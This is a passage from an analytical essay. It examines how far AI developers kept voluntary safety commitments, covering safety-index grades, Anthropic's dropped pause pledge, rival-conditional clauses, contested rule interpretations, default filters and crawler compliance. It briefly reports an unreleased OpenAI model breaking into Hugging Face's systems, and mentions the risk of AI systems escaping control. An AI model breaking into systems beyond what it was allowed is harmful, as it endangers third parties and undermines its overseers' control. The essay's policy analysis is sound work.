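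The wording also gave companies a lot of leeway in how they met their commitments. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, and a promise to "empower" safety teams could mean almost anything. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

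Cost alone doesn't explain which promises companies kept, because they scored poorly on some inexpensive ones. Paying outsiders who report flaws costs a large company little, and publicising the payments attracts more reports. But companies averaged only 34% on the commitment covering outside reports, and half of them scored zero.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment that covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of these areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that could escape human control.

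| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

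The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. But they and xAI also published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though the institute judged that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

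The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of an earlier edition of the index that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the seven reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. It also reported Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models.

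Disclosure affects these grades too. The four companies with the lowest scores are the four that didn't answer the institute's survey. They may care less about safety, or they may have lost marks because they didn't disclose safety practices they do have. The retreat from pause pledges is stronger evidence than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

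The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

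Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the first version of its policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed itself to loosen the policy substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

By May 2025, Anthropic had widened the exception to its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to "pause training until we have implemented" the required security. But Anthropic now said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

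The same version stopped requiring the security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model barely changed the risk. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic began applying it to its models that month.

The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second, more demanding list, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay in only two situations, both of which concern models able to speed up AI research dramatically:

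- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

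The case that matters most for a race falls between these situations. Anthropic has promised no delay if it is level with a careless rival. The company added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, kept the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

Anthropic said it dropped the promise because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, so it dropped the promise because of a harm it expected.

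In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The US federal government had also turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

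People who helped write or run the policy put more weight on competition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quoted Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy's first version, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

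The pressure Karnofsky described is a general problem with promises of the form "if our model can do X, we will stop", because the company that would have to stop also decides whether the model can do X. If a pause would cost $500 million and a test result is borderline, the people reading the result have a strong financial reason to call it negative, even if nobody intends to cheat. Under a rule that required an outside tester, a pause would cost the company just as much, but the company would no longer judge the result.

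Anthropic followed much of the old policy while it was in force. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that the policy required, and wrote that it had done so "at reasonable costs". These safeguards included the classifiers whose cost it later reduced. Its own review of the first year listed only small lapses, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some standard techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

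### Clauses that depend on rivals

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other developers had already made their safeguards conditional on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others in the field did.

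| Policy | What lets the developer relax | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | To consult governments and explain itself publicly |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
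| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A capable rival is close and not demonstrably safe | To publish regular reports on its models' risks |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the later clauses, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

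Clauses that let a company drop a safeguard when a rival does allow one company's failure to spread to the others. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of dropping an expensive safeguard for reasons of their own. The chance that at least one drops it is 34%. Unconditional promises would still bind the others, but if all four have these clauses, one company's decision frees the rest, and the safeguard could disappear from the whole industry.

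How much that matters depends on the danger. Once one developer drops a safeguard against misuse, the other developers' caution achieves less, because an attacker can use the model without the safeguard. This is the strongest point in favour of the clauses. But the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control is separate at each company. If four developers each run a 1% risk of such an accident, any one of them can remove about a quarter of the total risk by being careful, whatever the other three do. The clauses don't distinguish between these two dangers.

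A conditional promise could also help by giving rivals a reason to improve. In the second situation Anthropic describes, it will match its rivals' safety if they can show that they are safe. But the promise requires strong evidence about every capable competitor, and Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met.

### Rules that got in the way of a release

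Some developers left their written rules in place but concluded that the rules didn't apply to the product they were about to launch. Gallagher described three such cases in an account from the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises and campaigns for stricter ones.

xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing that rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%.

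In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require that models in this class have safeguards against pursuing aims of their own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, though two outside analysts concluded that it was clear. The company said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it acknowledged it had no robust way to measure.

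That month, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on one difficult test. Google told the Midas Project that its published evaluation of the older model covered the upgrade, and later said it had run further checks. A week later, Google published an evaluation of a new model. Gallagher took this as a sign that the upgrade had been running on the new model all along.

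Google's lapse, if it was one, would have been easy to avoid. Publishing the evaluation a week earlier would mostly have required paperwork, or Google could have delayed the release by a week. xAI's rule was harder to follow because it would have blocked a finished product. Each company interpreted its own rule, and no outside body could settle the dispute before the release.

A law that enforces a company's own safety framework, as California's does, gives the company a reason to keep its legally binding promises modest, because it can be fined for breaking them. Just before the Californian law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document in May and kept the Preparedness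 Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as a separate policy.

### Preset content filters

Most of the promises above require a company to act, so they are weak evidence of how well defaults last. The filters that cloud companies preset for business customers are better evidence. Two of the largest providers changed theirs in September 2024, in opposite directions.

Google's Gemini models came with adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. By default, these blocked anything Google's classifiers rated as at least moderately likely to be harmful. When Google released updated Gemini 1.5 models, it announced on its developer blog that it would no longer apply the filters by default, so that developers could choose their own settings. Its documentation for Gemini 2.5 also listed them as off by default. Google still blocked some content,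 such as material that endangers children, whatever settings the customer chose, and it trains the models to refuse many requests.

Microsoft tightened the default filters for customers who used OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. By default, the filters already blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or worse. According to Microsoft's release notes, new deployments would also block text copied from protected works and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Customers could adjust the filters but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the main ones off. Existing deployments kept their old settings, much as older pension plans were exempt from the duty to enrol workers automatically.

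Amazon's Bedrock offered similar filters, but customers had to set them up. A bank that rented a model and never opened the settings would therefore have been better protected with Microsoft than with Google or Amazon.

The three companies compete for the same customers, so competition alone can't explain why they chose different defaults. The defaults may have differed because Microsoft sells mainly to large organisations that fear embarrassment, while Google was trying to win over independent developers who complained about needless refusals. If so, each company chose the default its customers wanted. That is good for safety when customers themselves dislike the risk, but bad when the risk falls on someone else.

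For the most dangerous subjects, developers set requirements rather than defaults that customers can change. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons are mandatory for any customer the company hasn't vetted and exempted. The companies that know these models best have evidently decided that an adjustable default isn't enough when one careless customer could help cause a catastrophe.

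### AI crawlers and robots.txt

AI companies face another default when they collect text from the web. Under a convention dating from 1994, a website can publish a small file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors, or crawlers, may read which pages. Reading the file takes a crawler almost no effort, and the convention itself sets no penalty for ignoring it. Do Not Track is similar in both ways, but with robots.txt a website can see in its own records who ignored the request.

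In a controlled test described in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's websites and recorded how 130 self-identified crawlers behaved over 40 days. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Some kinds, including those that fetch pages for AI search engines, rarely checked the robots.txt file.

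Compliance also seems to have got worse as AI search grew. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI crawlers ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests at the end of 2024 and in about 13% by the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about crawlers, and its customers aren't a random sample of websites. Part of the increase may also reflect a dispute about what robots.txt covers. Some AI companies argue that software fetching a page to answer a user's question is acting for that user and isn't a crawler.

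The Duke result fits the idea that companies are less likely to comply when they lose more by complying. A crawler can easily read a robots.txt file, but obeying it means giving up text, and stricter instructions mean giving up more. An AI search engine that can't read today's news will also give worse answers than a rival that ignores the file.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites unless the owner chose to let them in. Previously, an owner who did nothing let the crawlers in. Unlike robots.txt, the block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation, because Cloudflare refuses the connection. Over a million customers had already switched on an optional version of the block, so many owners evidently wanted it.

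A month later, Cloudflare tested whether crawlers obeyed such refusals. It set up new websites that no search engine listed, banned all crawlers from them, and asked AI services about their contents. It reported that ChatGPT's crawler read the ban and stopped, while the AI search company Perplexity returned details from the sites, apparently by using a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare gains from blocking crawlers because it sells a service that lets websites charge them for entry. But the two companies compete in AI search, so their different results suggest that competition doesn't force every company to ignore such bans.

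### Costly steps that nobody had promised

Several developers have recently made sacrifices for safety that no law or pledge required. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

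Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training anyway. The delay is evidence that a company can put safety ahead of speed without being forced to, but it is weaker evidence that such steps reduce danger by much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals haven't stopped.

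The six-week delay also came at a convenient time for Anthropic, which was widely seen as leading the field and could wait with less fear of falling behind. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that asked Congress to slow the whole industry, a request that is more persuasive from a company that has just slowed down itself. These points don't make the delay insincere, but they do make it a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

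In August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its circumstances differed from Anthropic's because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. A further accident could have led to expensive lawsuits and the loss of many customers. In the threshold model, that risk reduces the gain from leaving the safe option, so even a purely commercial company might have paused.

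The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The safeguard suits a company that publishes its model weights, as Moonshot did in November, because anyone who downloads a model can turn off a filter but would have to retrain the model to restore missing knowledge.

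Moonshot kept its position despite the sacrifice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index of progress on 3 December. Few ordinary customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, so the commercial loss was probably small. The safety gain may have been small too. The previous model had scored only 33% on the same test, so even after the removal, the new one was far better at hacking than any earlier Moonshot model.

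### Cost, competition and other explanations

Companies seem to have kept expensive promises less well than cheap ones. The best comparison is between promises in Anthropic's policy, because the company, the period and the people were the same. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could provide at reasonable cost and gave up the promise that might have stopped it from training models. Across the industry, companies kept publishing frameworks and evaluations, while four of them weakened their pledges to pause. Companies also dropped their bans on military use, which had shut them out of a large market.

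Companies have not always kept cheap commitments and dropped expensive ones. Many signatories apparently never set up a cheap scheme for reporting flaws, and xAI published its full safety framework six months after its own deadline. Neither lapse gave a company an obvious advantage over its rivals, so neglect is a more likely cause than competition. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, voluntarily accepted expensive delays. The pattern is also hard to test because people can easily label a promise expensive after a company has dropped it. Nobody outside these companies knows what a pause would have cost, and no researcher has rated a full list of promises by cost in advance and then checked which ones companies kept.

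Anthropic's new wording suggests that competition mattered. The company blamed both ambiguous thresholds and its rivals. If ambiguity had been the only problem, it could have replaced the thresholds with the broader safety arguments it now uses and kept an unconditional promise to pause until it could make them. Instead, it kept the promise only for when it is well ahead or its competitors are safe, so that pausing wouldn't hand the lead to a careless rival.

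Politics probably contributed. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became dangerous, governments would be ready to require the same safeguards of every developer, but by early 2026 that looked unlikely in Washington. The effect of politics is hard to separate from that of competition, since a law mattered to Anthropic largely because it would bind the other developers.

Competition explains less about why companies in similar positions behaved differently. Google and Microsoft changed their filters in opposite directions in the same month, ChatGPT's crawler obeyed a ban that Perplexity's allegedly evaded, and xAI, which was behind its competitors, broke a rule within a week of writing it. Customers, recent accidents and the views of a few executives seem to have made a difference. Written promises were also a poor guide to what companies did. Anthropic never had to pause training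 under an earlier policy that could require it, but later paused under a policy that has no such requirement.
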